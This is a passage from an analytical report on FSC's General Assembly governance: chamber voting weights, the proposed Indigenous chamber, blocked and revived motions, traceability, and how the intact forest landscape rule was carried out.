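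They also voted down Motion 14/2025, which aimed to develop the network in the Global South by encouraging new national offices there. FSC's *Motions Outcome* lists a similar proposal, Motion 59/2021, as rejected. A national office can explain drafts in the local language and bring members together before an Assembly, so members without one have to do more of this themselves. Members may have voted no for other reasons, such as the cost.

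FSC gives southern members priority for travel support, but money is not the only barrier to attending. Visa problems kept some members of FSC's Indigenous committee away from the 2017 Assembly in Vancouver, according to *Ready for Fourth Chamber?* (Kanatbek kyzy, 2017). Online voting has since let members take part from home if they have a good internet connection and a convenient time zone.

Under FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025), a single proxy could in principle represent all 187 individuals in the southern environmental sub-chamber. Together, their votes carry as much weight as those of seven northern environmental organisations. Proxies allow absent members' votes to count, but someone else negotiates for them.

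Members can also lose their vote by falling behind on fees. Under the statutes, fees must not discriminate against southern members, but any member more than five months behind automatically loses its rights in the Assembly, and two years without payment is grounds for expulsion. Small organisations that depend on project grants are probably most at risk.

All of this makes it harder for southern members to shape a text before the vote. It is much less clear how often it has changed the result. A united southern sub-chamber can reject a text it had no part in writing, but passing a rule of its own takes people with the time and money to draft it and find allies.

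### The case for an Indigenous chamber

Principle 3 of FSC's global requirements requires forest managers to identify and uphold Indigenous peoples' legal and customary rights to own, use and manage their land. Indigenous members have no reserved share of the vote on that principle and vote in the existing chambers, mostly the social one. In its northern half, at least 14 of the 47 organisations are Indigenous nations or organisations, including nine Canadian First Nations and two Sámi groups. Together, these 14 have about 13% of the social chamber's vote. Even if all 14 objected, members could weaken Principle 3 with a bare majority in that chamber, provided enough members of the other two chambers voted for the change.

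Indigenous peoples have a formal channel to the board through the Permanent Indigenous Peoples Committee, which advises but does not vote. The 2011 Assembly agreed to create the committee, and FSC set it up in 2013 with representatives from all regions of the world. The FSC Indigenous Foundation, a sister organisation, says the board must seek the committee's advice on Indigenous matters. The committee's chair in 2025 was Alina Santiago of Ixtlán de Juárez, whom FSC describes as an individual member of the southern social chamber. Her vote was about 0.015% of the total, a fifteenth of the vote her community holds as an organisation.

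In 2017, the committee argued for a fourth chamber through a proposal called Motion 3. Russell Diabo, an adviser to Wolf Lake First Nation in Canada, based the case on self-determination. He told Kanatbek kyzy that he did not want Europeans to decide Indigenous issues. By that argument, Indigenous peoples hold rights over their forests and are not just another interest group to consult. Bradley Young of Canada's National Aboriginal Forestry Association pointed to the Indigenous chamber that FSC already had in his country (Rehnström, 2017).

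FSC members have split a chamber before, separating social groups from the environmental groups that outnumbered them. Indigenous organisations now share a chamber with trade unions, and a union whose members work for a timber company may disagree with them about logging on Indigenous land.

In Vancouver, an audience member asked about people who live in forests but are not necessarily defined as Indigenous, and Young accepted that the proposal would have to deal with this. Long-settled forest communities could have less influence than their Indigenous neighbours if FSC defined eligibility narrowly, but the chamber might no longer serve its purpose if the definition were too broad.

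A fourth chamber for Indigenous members would also fit poorly with the existing chambers, which sort members by interest rather than identity. An Indigenous timber business could belong in both the economic chamber and the new one. Peru's Nii Biri Maravillas del Bosque, which calls itself an Indigenous enterprise, is now in the economic chamber and might have to choose between them. The new chamber would also group members who agree about land rights but may disagree about logging.

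FSC still has three chambers, so the 2017 motion did not achieve its aim. The idea returned as Motion 05/2025. FSC proposed an exception to its ban on new motions during the Assembly week so that this one could be submitted, which suggests that people were still negotiating the text late in the process. Members most likely voted it down. The motion is on FSC's final list of 42, but it is not among the 16 that passed or the six that FSC lists as not voted on. Those six account for the whole difference between the 42 listed motions and the 36 that FSC says members voted on, so a withdrawal would not fit the numbers.

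The same Assembly did pass a motion to make certification easier for Indigenous peoples. At a session on Indigenous membership, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, who chairs the FSC Indigenous Foundation, called for stronger membership "not as charity, but as justice". FSC's account of the session, *Justice not charity* (2025), acknowledges that cultural, linguistic and systemic barriers persist. Australia's Indigenous Working Group described one response, which is to explain FSC with symbols and drawings as well as text.

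Members also rejected a motion to amend Principle 3 to protect Indigenous peoples living in voluntary isolation. By December FSC had published an advice note on such peoples in Peru, according to FSC Indigenous Foundation's *End-Of-The-Year series newsletter* (2025). An advice note for one country is narrower than a change to the global rules, but it shows that FSC can still act on an issue after members reject a motion about it. Indigenous people can also join the board through the existing chambers. Lorraine Rekmans of Serpent River First Nation was a board member in June 2026, according to FSC Indigenous Foundation's *The knowledge keepers* (2026).

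### How Canada does it

FSC Canada has had a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples, since it began. It told Canada's parliament that it added the chamber because Indigenous peoples play a critical role in developing and applying forest standards (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). FSC Canada says its board has eight directors, two from each chamber, and that only one other country has a dedicated Indigenous chamber.

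New Zealand used a similar arrangement for the group that developed its national standard. According to the country's forest owners' association, NZFOA, the Māori, economic, environmental and social chambers each had two representatives, except the social chamber, where three people shared two votes. The group decided by consensus.

Canada's experience shows that an FSC body can work with four chambers, but it is weaker evidence that a global one could. Canada's constitution recognises First Nations, Inuit and Métis peoples, so FSC Canada has a legal starting point for deciding who belongs in the Indigenous chamber. A worldwide chamber would have to apply one definition, or many national ones, in countries where governments disagree about who is Indigenous or whether anyone is. Canadian directors also make decisions for only one country, where Indigenous nations have considerable legal power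 over forestry whether or not they have a chamber.

### What a fourth chamber would do to the weights

The simplest version would give each of four chambers a quarter of the vote and split it equally between North and South, with the same 10% ceiling for individuals. Suppose the 14 northern Indigenous organisations move from the social chamber to the new one, a few individuals join them, and no other northern organisation moves or joins. The weights would change like this:

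| One organisation | Three chambers | Four chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic North | 0.063% | 0.047% |
| Environmental South | 0.375% | 0.281% |
| Social North, not Indigenous | 0.319% | 0.341% |
| Indigenous, North | 0.319% | 0.804% |

Companies and environmental groups would lose a quarter of their voting weight. The remaining northern social organisations would gain slightly, because their smaller share would be divided among fewer members. The Indigenous organisations' votes would count two and a half times as much as they do now.

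Business would return to the 25% of the vote it had in 1993. The other three chambers could reach 75% without it, above the two-thirds threshold, so a united economic chamber could no longer block a motion through its share of the vote alone. It would keep its veto only if FSC kept the rule that every chamber must approve a motion, which would also give Indigenous members a veto.

At first, very few organisations would hold that veto. About eight organisations in the southern social sub-chamber also appear to be Indigenous. If they moved too, those eight and two of the northern organisations could together block any motion. The smallest blocking group today is 47. Supporters could reply that the chamber would attract new members, and that FSC has never made a chamber's power depend on its size. Still, a majority in every existing chamber would have to accept that ten organisations could block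 something every member of those chambers wanted.

A veto would let Indigenous members stop Principle 3 from being weakened, but it would not help them strengthen it. The two-thirds test would be slightly easier to meet, because if one chamber were only 51% in favour, the others would have to average about 72%, compared with 74.5% now. But every motion, including those Indigenous members proposed, would need one more majority.

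## Which motions passed and which were blocked

Members passed most of the motions they voted on at the 2014 General Assembly in Seville, but rejected more than they passed at each of the last three assemblies, as the table shows.

| Assembly | Submitted | Voted on | Passed | Rejected | Share of votes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seville, 2014 | 96 or more | 32 | 19 | 13 | 59% |
| Vancouver, 2017 | 71 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 43% |
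| Online and Bali, 2021–22 | 59 or more | 36 | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| Panama City, 2025 | 49 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 44% |

The 2014 results come from Preferred by Nature's *FSC General Assembly 2014* (2014), which lists 19 motions as passed. FSC UK's *FSC General Assembly 2014* also lists 19, while FSC Canada lists 18. The submission totals for 2014 and 2021–22 are minimums, based on the highest motion number on record for each assembly. In 2017, the highest motion number matched the total submitted.

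The 2021–22 totals are the least certain. The pandemic split that assembly into an online session in October 2021 and a meeting in Bali a year later. FSC lists 15 motions that passed and 21 that did not, but FSC (2023) counts only 14 that passed in Bali. ATIBT's *FSC General Assembly 2021/2022* (2021) reports that members voted on nine motions in the online session, and FSC's lists seem to omit at least some of them. Neither list includes a Climate Emergency Motion that FSC's website for members marks as passed.

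FSC lists 16 successful motions for 2025, but *FSC Passes Motion 30* (2025), an article on the trade news site Wood Central, reports 28. Of the 42 motions that reached the assembly, 20 failed and six never came to a vote. Dominic Robinson, chief executive of Soil Association Certification, said some of the six were low in the voting order and the assembly ran out of time.

### How the chambers voted in 2017

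The most detailed public record of the chambers' votes is FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017). Members voted with coloured cards when the debate pointed to a clear result. FSC held a weighted ballot when the likely result was unclear or when someone asked for one. The report gives chamber results for 16 ballots. Four motions passed, and the table shows the yes votes for the 12 that failed.

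| 2017 motion | Economic | Environmental | Social | Overall | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38: Develop the idea of Indigenous cultural landscapes | 47.5% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 78.4% | Economic majority |
| 25: Public digital maps of certified forests | 41.8% | 95.7% | 84.2% | 73.9% | Economic majority |
| 27: Guidelines on humane animal management | 35.0% | 91.5% | 80.6% | 69.0% | Economic majority |
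| 19: Strategy and tools for forest restoration | 33.5% | 72.5% | 96.4% | 67.5% | Economic majority |
| 2: More say for each chamber over its own directors | 47.3% | 58.3% | 87.9% | 64.5% | Economic majority, two thirds |
| 30: Policy on influencing governments | 55.5% | 56.7% | 80.0% | 64.1% | Two thirds |
| 5: French as an official language | 47.5% | 49.0% | 94.2% | 63.6% | Economic and environmental majorities, two thirds |
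| 64: Links between local members and the board | 62.3% | 45.1% | 75.3% | 60.9% | Environmental majority, two thirds |
| 50: Workers' rights in chain-of-custody rules | 21.0% | 45.5% | 87.3% | 51.3% | Economic and environmental majorities, two thirds |
| 8: Changes to public consultations | 69.3% | 37.9% | 39.9% | 49.0% | Environmental and social majorities, two thirds |
| 20: Certification in protected areas | 26.7% | 36.4% | 82.5% | 48.5% | Economic and environmental majorities, two thirds |
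| 3: A fourth, Indigenous chamber | 6.6% | 14.2% | 60.5% | 27.1% | Economic and environmental majorities, two thirds |

In all 16 ballots, the overall figure is the simple average of the three chambers' figures. So, at least in 2017, a chamber kept its full third of the vote even if many of its members abstained. FSC's statutes and rules of procedure are unclear on this point.

Four motions won two thirds of the overall vote and failed only because the economic chamber had no majority in favour. No motion with that much overall support failed because of an NGO chamber. The NGO chambers did stop some proposals that companies liked. Motion 8, for example, would have limited FSC to three working groups at a time. It won 69% of the economic vote but less than 40% in each of the other chambers. It would have failed even without the requirement for a majority in each chamber, because a motion that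 both NGO chambers dislike has almost no chance of reaching two thirds overall.

Environmental members also voted against six of the twelve motions, including the one on workers' rights. They opposed the proposed Indigenous chamber almost as much as companies did, and even in the social chamber two fifths of the vote went against it.

Grant Rosoman, a Greenpeace adviser who had attended eight assemblies, thought the voting had changed in Vancouver. In a 2017 Mongabay commentary, *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose*, he accused the economic chamber of voting as a block to defeat motions that the other chambers considered a high priority. Members called the mass of red cards the "red sea". Rosoman objected that companies had not explained their votes or joined the negotiations beforehand, and he suspected that they mostly wanted to keep costs down. He was especially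 annoyed about the maps because the palm oil industry's certification scheme already required them, even though he said people generally considered it weaker than FSC.

The ballots only partly support the charge of block voting. The economic chamber was the most divided of the three, with an average of 65% of its vote on the chamber's winning side, compared with 71% in the environmental chamber and 83% in the social chamber. It rejected the motion on Indigenous cultural landscapes with 52.5% against. However, the ballots may understate its unity, because members voted with cards on the clearest cases, and Rosoman was describing those card votes. Vote counts also cannot show whether companies stayed out of the negotiations, as he complained.

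Within days, members passed a weaker version of one of the four motions that companies had blocked. The blocked motion, Motion 38, would have had experts, including Indigenous ones, recommend how to apply the concept of Indigenous cultural landscapes under three of FSC's principles. The concept recognises the territories of Indigenous peoples. The weaker version, Motion 71, was apparently the only motion submitted during the assembly, and it left out the experts and their recommendations. Its entire text is one sentence declaring that FSC supports such landscapes and respects Indigenous peoples' right to consent in intact forest landscapes, which are large areas of natural forest with little sign of human disturbance. Five years later, members passed a motion on intact forest landscapes that, according to FSC, also requires recognition of Indigenous cultural landscapes.

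### The disputed votes in Bali

The best-known claim that business blocks reform at FSC concerns the 2022 meeting and comes from Earthsight, an NGO that investigates illegal logging and has long criticised FSC. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* gives partial results for three rejected motions and says the economic chamber vetoed all three. If FSC counted votes as it did in 2017, the missing figures can be calculated from the published ones.

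Motion 30/2020 would have introduced a system to track volumes of certified material through the whole supply chain. It had 74% of the overall vote, 90% of the environmental vote and 46% of the economic vote. The social chamber's share must therefore have been about

3 × 74 − 90 − 46 = 86%

Rounding could change this figure by two or three points without affecting the conclusion. The motion easily passed the two-thirds test and had large majorities in both NGO chambers. It failed only because the economic chamber voted 54 to 46 against it.

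A small number of members could have changed that result by switching their votes. With the mid-2025 membership and full turnout, about 22 northern companies or 16 southern ones would have had to switch from no to yes. With half the turnout, about half as many would have had to switch.

Motion 54/2021 concerned companies that have chain-of-custody certificates but may not handle any certified wood. According to Earthsight, it would have required companies that advertise their certificates to handle at least some. Its milder title referred to "motivating" them to increase their certified share. The motion won 69% of the vote overall and 93% in the environmental chamber, which implies about 88% in the social chamber, but 74% of the economic chamber's vote was against it. It would also have passed under a plain two-thirds rule, though the economic chamber opposed it much more broadly than it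 opposed volume tracking.

The third motion fits Earthsight's description less well. In Motion 5/2020, proposers from FSC UK called for a change of culture at FSC's headquarters, which they considered bureaucratic and remote from members. The motion received 52% of the vote overall and 29% of the economic vote, so support in the two NGO chambers must have averaged about 63.5% ((3 × 52 − 29) / 2). That is below two thirds, so the motion would have failed even if companies had supported it at the same rate as NGOs. With the NGO votes as they were, it needed about 73% of the economic vote to pass, well above a simple majority.

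"Vetoed by industry" is accurate for Motions 30 and 54 but only partly explains why Motion 5 failed. "Industry" is also imprecise, because the chamber totals do not show which kinds of economic member voted no. Kingfisher, the British owner of B&Q, was one of the keenest supporters of volume tracking, although NGOs had wanted to keep B&Q out of FSC's decisions in 1993.

The NGO chambers also used their votes defensively in Bali. Motion 34/2021, proposed by a board member, would have changed the grounds and procedure for expelling members. It won 73% support in the economic chamber, but the social and environmental chambers blocked it. Earthsight believed that FSC could have used it to expel NGOs that had signed a critical open letter the year before. Even without a veto, the NGOs might have had enough votes to defeat the motion, because it would still have needed an average of 63.5% support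 in the other two chambers. In 2025, members passed a motion to strengthen the code of conduct for members and others. Outsiders cannot tell whether it revived any part of the earlier proposal.

NGOs and companies sometimes agreed. In the same week, the environmental chamber voted 90% in favour of a later cut-off date for converting natural forest to plantations, a change the pulp and paper industry had wanted for years.

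### Traceability, from Bali to Panama

FSC-certified companies can buy and sell timber without reporting the volumes to FSC, according to Wood Central. Auditors check each trader's invoices, but nobody routinely compares the amount of certified material entering the supply chain with the amount sold at the end. If a sawmill sells a factory 100 cubic metres of certified timber and the factory records 150, an auditor who sees only the factory's books may find nothing wrong. The extra 50 would show up if both companies had to confirm the sale in a shared database.

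People disagree about how much false labelling there is. Earthsight has warned that 20 to 30% of certification claims could be fraudulent. Wood Central repeats this figure without explaining its basis. Ewan Brown of Kingfisher, a former FSC auditor, thinks even 5% would be too much. In an interview with Holst (2025) in *Be brave, be part of the solution*, he points to regions that reported increases of thousands of percent in certified birch plywood despite restrictions on logging.

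FSC disputed the allegations before the 2025 vote. According to Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe*, FSC called Preferred by Nature's references to widespread false claims outdated and said they lacked verified evidence. It pointed to its own checks on birch plywood since 2023, which had led it to block four certificate holders. It also cited an investigation in Kazakhstan, after which two companies left the system and FSC barred another from recertification.

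The small number of cases does not prove that fraud is rare. In these investigations, FSC compares the volumes that companies along a supply chain have recorded, often on paper. Peter Feilberg of Preferred by Nature told Wood Central that this method covers only a tiny share of the volume traded and often takes one to two years, by which time the products have reached customers. A central system would help to reduce fraud and to settle the argument about how common it is.

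The motion that failed in Bali called for FSC to implement such a system. Brown told Holst that it had missed "quorum" in the economic chamber by a few votes, though he presumably meant a majority. Kingfisher then revised the proposal to address companies' worries about data security, cost and gaps in technology. Under the new motion, which WWF seconded, FSC would first commission a study and then plan the system, with longer deadlines. The system would have to meet recognised security standards, and an independent party would check that it did.

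The wording of Motion 30/2025 seems to have softened again before the vote. The motion was originally called "Control on False Claims on FSC Products", but its final title refers to "a roadmap for a digital information and volume control system". Tree Frog Creative's *FSC Passed Motion to Control False Claims for FSC Products* (2025) quotes a text under which FSC "shall gradually phase in a requirement" for certificate holders to use the system, with full implementation by 2030. The article uses the old title, so its quotation probably comes from an earlier draft.

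As Robinson describes it, the motion that passed is more cautious. Its aim is still for every company with a chain-of-custody certificate to report each sale of FSC material, including the volume and species, and for the customer to confirm it. But FSC must first assess how this would affect companies, how to protect their data and what it would cost. A roadmap would follow, with a target date of 2030.

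FSC has since described the commitment in still weaker terms. FSC's *Voices from the General Assembly* (2025), published five weeks after the vote, refers to a roadmap towards "possible implementation by 2030", which the next assembly will review in 2028. In its annual report for 2025, FSC says members voted to "evaluate the potential adoption" of a system and to outline a process for further discussion. A company that voted yes could reasonably argue in 2028 that it had agreed only to a study.

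In 2025, FSC launched FSC Trace, a platform that records verified transactions. Certificate holders can use it, but a general duty to report volumes still depends on the roadmap. According to Lesprom, FSC's board made the system's integrity a global priority for 2026.

The softer text probably helped the motion pass the economic chamber, but it may not be the only reason. Brown also credited the European Union's deforestation regulation, which makes companies prove that their products are deforestation-free. He thought the regulation had accustomed companies to digital tracing, while smartphones and cloud services had made tracing practical for small producers. Some companies might therefore have accepted the original motion by 2025. A breakdown of the vote by chamber could at least show whether the new text passed the economic chamber narrowly or comfortably.

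### Deadlock, delay or compromise

Members rejected one traceability motion and passed another at the next assembly, so the dispute was not a deadlock in the sense used here. The resulting compromise caused a long delay. NGOs and their allies wanted a system in 2022 and got an assessment in 2025, a review in 2028 and perhaps a system in 2030. "Deadlock" will be a much fairer description if the 2028 assembly rejects a binding requirement that most of the vote supports.

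Motions on other subjects have also come back after a defeat. The table compares motions by title and, where available, text, so later versions may differ in substance. Percentages are shares of the overall vote.

| Subject | Earlier result | 2022 or 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| French as an official language | Rejected in 2017 with 63.6% | Passed in 2022 |
| Forest restoration | Rejected in 2017 with 67.5% | Passed in 2025 |
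| Virtual General Assemblies | Rejected in 2021–22 | Passed in 2025 |
| Volume tracking | Rejected in 2022 with 74% | Passed in 2025, as a roadmap |
| Humane animal management | Rejected in 2017 with 69.0% and again in 2021–22 | Not voted on in 2025 |
| Share of certified material that companies handle | Rejected in 2022 with 69% | One motion rejected and one not voted on in 2025 |
| Indigenous chamber | Rejected in 2017 with 27.1% | Rejected in 2025 |

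The proposal for an Indigenous chamber has failed twice, but this was not deadlock, because most of the vote in 2017 was against it. The animal management motion is the strongest candidate for deadlock. It had more than two thirds of the vote in 2017 and has come up at three assemblies without passing. However, members ranked the 2025 version too low for it to reach a vote, which suggests that many of its supporters do not consider it urgent. The motions on certified material are a weaker candidate because the changes sought in 2025 may have been rather different from those sought earlier.

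In September 2025, FSC released a tool that lets forest managers add the boundaries of their certified land to a public map. This gives NGOs some of what they wanted, but the motion that companies rejected in 2017 would have made the maps compulsory for all certificate holders except smallholders and communities. Because the tool is voluntary, the managers with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to use it.

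Motions on workers' rights took longer to pass. In 2014, the social chamber proposed a motion to integrate the conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO) more effectively into FSC's system. According to Preferred by Nature, opponents supported the conventions but objected to the wording, and blamed the social chamber for not consulting them earlier. Others replied that the social chamber lacked the resources for such negotiations. When the motion failed, social members walked out, leaving the assembly without the quorum it needed to vote until they came back. The 2017 motion on workers in the supply chain then won only 21% of the economic vote. In Bali, members passed motions giving trade unions access to workers and letting workers elect their own safety representatives.

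These demands were narrower than the earlier ones. They needed a majority of the economic chamber's vote to pass, so the chamber was willing to accept some new obligations for certified companies. This history doesn't fit very well with either Rosoman's fear of a permanent "red sea" or FSC's usual description of the assembly as a meeting of minds.

Pass rates are not conclusive, because proposers decide which motions to bring to a vote. In 2017 they withdrew 31 of the 71 submitted, 22 of them at the assembly. Some withdrawals probably reflected agreement. Rosoman describes a "super motion" on smallholders and communities that combined a set of proposals and won unanimous support. Other proposers may have given up because they expected a veto. In 2021, according to ATIBT, FSC postponed three of the twelve motions planned for the online session because members could not agree on their wording.

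Suppose members submit 40 motions and withdraw 20 that they expect the economic chamber to block. If 16 of the remaining 20 pass, the pass rate is 80%, even though the prospect of a veto stopped half of the proposals. If members had put all 40 to a vote and the chamber had blocked those 20, the pass rate would have been 40%, with the same disagreements among members.

Amendments also make pass rates harder to interpret, because an amended motion that passes counts as a success regardless of who conceded what. Proposers amended 28 motions during the 2017 assembly, including 12 of the 15 that passed. One of these began as a plan to assess whether protecting intact forest landscapes was economically viable in tropical forests. The version that passed also covered environmental and social effects, with particular attention to Indigenous peoples.

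Pass rates also weight all motions equally. Of the 16 motions that passed in 2025, one updated terminology in the statutes, and another could eventually require tens of thousands of companies to report every sale. Judging by their titles, at least eight of the 20 that failed were about how FSC runs itself, including its human resources, staff training and "ways of working". Losing those probably mattered less to most NGOs than losing the three on certification integrity, auditor oversight and remedies for past harm.

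A passed motion may not change much, either. By October 2021, FSC had fully implemented only five of the 15 motions from 2017, according to ATIBT. One of the 15 required a protocol to guide the board in assigning members to chambers. Eight years after that motion, members passed another on the criteria for such a protocol.

Testing the deadlock claim properly would require tracking subjects, rather than individual motions, from one assembly to the next. Researchers would need each motion's original and final text, the reasons for any withdrawal, and the vote in each sub-chamber, including abstentions. People who did not know the results could rate how much each motion would change FSC's rules. A subject would count as deadlocked if motions on it repeatedly won more than half of the overall vote but still failed, and no compromise gave their supporters most of what they wanted.

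FSC must already have many of these figures, since it calculates the weighted votes. It published chamber totals for 2017, but its public lists for 2021–22 and 2025 show only which motions passed, failed or never came to a vote. Publishing the chamber totals for the 2022 motion on animal management would be a useful start. If that motion again won two thirds of the vote but lost in the economic chamber, it would be at least one fairly clear case of deadlock.

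## From an approved motion to a rule in the forest

Under FSC's statutes, a motion that members have passed outranks every other kind of decision in the organisation. According to the clause quoted in FSC's rules of procedure, the board and the secretariat (FSC's permanent staff) cannot modify the motion, and nobody in FSC may issue a policy or guidance note that contradicts its intent. The board must ensure that staff implement it in a reasonable time. If this seems impossible or has unwanted side effects, the board must tell the members.

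The clause leaves room for disagreement about a motion's intent and about how long is reasonable. A motion usually sets a general aim, and somebody else has to turn it into instructions that a forest manager can follow and an auditor can check.

### Who writes the rule

Staff begin with a work plan and a timetable. For a rule about forest management, a technical working group then drafts generic indicators, which are model requirements for the whole world. The national groups adapt these to their own forests. Once certification bodies start auditing against the new standard, Assurance Services International (ASI) checks their work.

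At each stage, the side that lost the vote can still weaken the rule. It can argue for looser wording in the generic indicators, ask a national group for an exception, or persuade the board that the rule is doing harm. The winners can add details that the Assembly had no time to debate. Neither side has full control, since FSC tries to balance its working groups by chamber, as it does the board.

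These groups can work for years, which probably favours organisations that can pay someone to attend. The trade association ATIBT, for example, sits on the Focus Forests Advisory Group, which is revising FSC's rules on intact forest. Delay also helps those who prefer the existing rule, unless the motion specifies what happens when the drafters miss their deadline.

### Greenpeace's motion of 2014

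FSC defines an intact forest landscape as an area of at least 50,000 hectares, and at least 10 kilometres wide, that human economic activity has barely influenced. *Intact Forest Landscapes* (Davies, 2025), a discussion paper that FSC commissioned, traces the idea to maps of northern European Russia that Greenpeace Russia and Global Forest Watch published in 2001. The world had 12.8 million square kilometres of such landscapes in 2000 and had lost about 7% of that area by 2013, mostly in the tropics.

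Greenpeace International, which has since left FSC, proposed Motion 65 at the 2014 Assembly in Seville. AMATA, a company in the southern economic sub-chamber, and the Danish NGO Verdens Skove seconded it, and it won a majority in all three chambers. FSC's *High Conservation Value 2 (HCV2)* (2014) contains the text, which required national groups to write indicators that "aim to protect the vast majorities" of these landscapes. The indicators had to respect the consent of Indigenous and other forest peoples, and could allow limited development in the protected core if it brought clear and lasting benefits for conservation and communities.

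The motion's best-known number, 80%, was only a fallback. If a country had no suitable standard in force by the end of 2016, certificate holders there would have to protect a core of at least 80% of the intact forest inside each forest they managed.

None of the motion's three sponsors came from the social chamber, which may help explain why critics thought the motion largely ignored Indigenous peoples. Last-minute changes only partly resolved that complaint. The rules now require a sponsor from each chamber.

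Many members also misunderstood what they were voting for. Davies reports that many in tropical countries thought a landscape could stay intact under reduced-impact logging, which limits damage to the surrounding forest. But even fairly careful logging usually needs roads, and a road can be enough to end a forest's intact status. In 2014, proposers could change a motion right up to the vote, and FSC did not assess its effects beforehand. Davies says many members now regret the result.

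### What 80% means for a logging company

The fallback took effect on 1 January 2017 through an "advice note", a binding instruction to certificate holders and auditors. According to FSC, it expired country by country as national standards came into force. Logging and road building could affect no more than 20% of the intact forest in a managed area, and could not shrink any intact landscape below 50,000 hectares. Companies got no transition period. FSC's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Advice Note for the Motion 65* (2019) explains that advice notes generally have none and that members had adopted the motion in 2014.

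Ignoring the 50,000-hectare condition, the area left for logging is

*area open to logging = total area − protected share × intact area*

Suppose a company manages 100,000 hectares, of which 90,000 are intact. If it must protect 80% of the intact area, it sets aside 72,000 hectares and can log the other 28,000. If it must protect 50%, it sets aside 45,000 and can log 55,000, almost twice as much. Under the 80% rule, a company must set aside more than half of its whole area if more than 62.5% of that area is intact (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

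Many companies in tropical countries hold a government concession rather than owning the forest, and their licence and management plan commit them to agreed harvest levels. If a company took the volume planned for 100,000 hectares from only 28,000, it would harvest 3.6 times as much timber per hectare. Motion 65 called for lower harvests where necessary to prevent this, but a company that reduces its harvest risks breaching its agreement with the government.

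FSC's revised generic indicators on intact forest took effect only in July 2018. Without the fallback clause, companies would have had at least another 18 months under the old rules, which the clause's proposers presumably wanted to prevent.

### How "vast majority" became "more than half"

The 2018 indicators kept 80% as the norm but let national groups set a different threshold. In 2019 the board approved guidance that let them go lower if there was evidence that 80% was not achieving the greatest conservation gains. Protection still had to exceed 50%, on the grounds that protecting the "vast majority" of intact forest implied protecting more than half of it.

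This was a generous reading, since few people would call 51% a vast majority. But the motion had imposed 80% only where no suitable national standard existed, so a lower national figure did not contradict its wording. And under the board's voting rule, at least two environmental directors must have supported the guidance or gone along with it.

By July 2025, 44 countries with intact forest had an FSC standard, and the rules differed widely, as Davies found:

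| Share of intact forest that the standard protects | Countries |
|---|---|
| All of it (Norway), or no industrial activity allowed (Finland) | 2 |
| 80% | 19 |
| 70% (Guyana) | 1 |
| 51% (French Guiana) | 1 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 80%, or 50% under certain conditions (Brazil, Peru) | 2 |
| 80%, 50% or 30%, depending on conditions (Russia) | 1 |
| No threshold | 9 |

Six of the nine standards without a threshold were older than the 2018 indicators or too far advanced to include them. The nine standards that set the threshold at exactly 50% fell, strictly speaking, just short of the guidance. So the standards in 19 countries kept Greenpeace's number, but national groups in many others had negotiated something weaker.

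### Effects in the Congo Basin, Canada, Brazil and Russia

In 2017, members passed Motion 34, which asked for regional studies of Motion 65's effects. Independent consultants completed four in 2020 and 2021. The last column of this table, calculated from the studies' figures, shows how much of each region's intact forest would be affected by the choice between an 80% and a 50% rule.

| Region | Intact forest under formal protection | Intact forest inside FSC-certified areas | At stake between 80% and 50% |
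|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Amazon | 60% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Canada (three provinces) | 45–65% | 7% | 2.1% |
| Congo Basin (four countries) | 25% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Russia | None | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Even the strictest FSC rule could directly protect only a small share of the world's intact forest, but it could have large effects on individual companies and their workers. The Congo Basin study estimated that 80% protection would cut employment by 27%, while the Canadian study projected no job losses within ten years. The committee that oversaw the studies called the economic estimates a "worst case scenario" because they left out other ways of earning money from a forest.

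Russia's sliding scale now has nothing to apply to, because the country has no active FSC forest management certificates.

Besides companies, national groups and partner organisations in the tropics resisted the 80% rule. A discussion paper on the options for the 2022 Assembly (FSC, 2022) describes their letters, which had support across the chambers. These organisations warned that companies would drop their certificates or leave the concessions. Illegal loggers might then move in, or governments might give the land to companies without FSC certification.

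Voting power did little to help the countries most affected. In FSC Africa's *The core challenge*, Vincent Istace of the timber company Olam Agri complains that the Congo Basin has 7 million of FSC's 160 million certified hectares but only a fraction of the votes. Those hectares are only about 4% of the total, and FSC doesn't allocate votes by forest area, but his example shows how a global majority can set a rule whose burdens fall mostly on a few regions.

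### Exceptions, pilots and more exceptions

Four motions to change the intact forest rules were proposed for the 2022 Assembly in Bali. One would have withdrawn Motion 65. Members chose a milder one, Motion 23, which ATIBT had promoted. Under Motion 23, FSC was to look at protection across whole landscapes and, in the meantime, let national groups propose thresholds below half.

The resulting advice note was stricter than that. From January 2023, companies in Latin America and Central Africa could affect up to 50% of the intact forest they managed, instead of the usual 20%. To qualify, a company had to have held a certificate since the Bali meeting and exhausted all feasible options for logging elsewhere, and it had to use low-impact methods. The exception was due to end in December 2024, but FSC extended it to June 2026.

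In Bali, the economic chamber blocked a different solution, Motion 46, which the other two chambers supported. The motion would have had FSC develop incentives for protecting intact forest, with the money going mainly to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Davies gives possible reasons for its defeat, including the expectation that brands selling FSC products would pay into a fund. Loggers lose income when they leave a forest standing, and retailers might have had to make up that loss, so the two may have had different reasons to vote no.

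FSC then tested the landscape approach in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of the Congo. The idea was to find out how much of the surrounding landscape was already protected, talk to the people who live and work there, and set the requirement for certified companies accordingly. A company in a well-protected landscape might have to set aside less.

Before the pilots finished, ASI began to enforce the existing rule. It issued major non-conformities to certification bodies that had not acted when companies' management plans ignored the intact forest requirements. FSC's local staff feared that Brazil might lose 1.5 to 2.5 million of its 9.5 million certified hectares, and the Republic of the Congo about 3 million, nearly all of its certified area.

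In March 2025, the board approved two exemptions for existing certificate holders in the pilot countries, valid until the end of 2026. One let companies keep government-approved plans that predated the intact forest rules, as long as they did not overharvest outside the protected cores. The other allowed a small amount of logging inside the cores if local dialogues confirmed strong protection in the wider landscape and strong support for a lower threshold.

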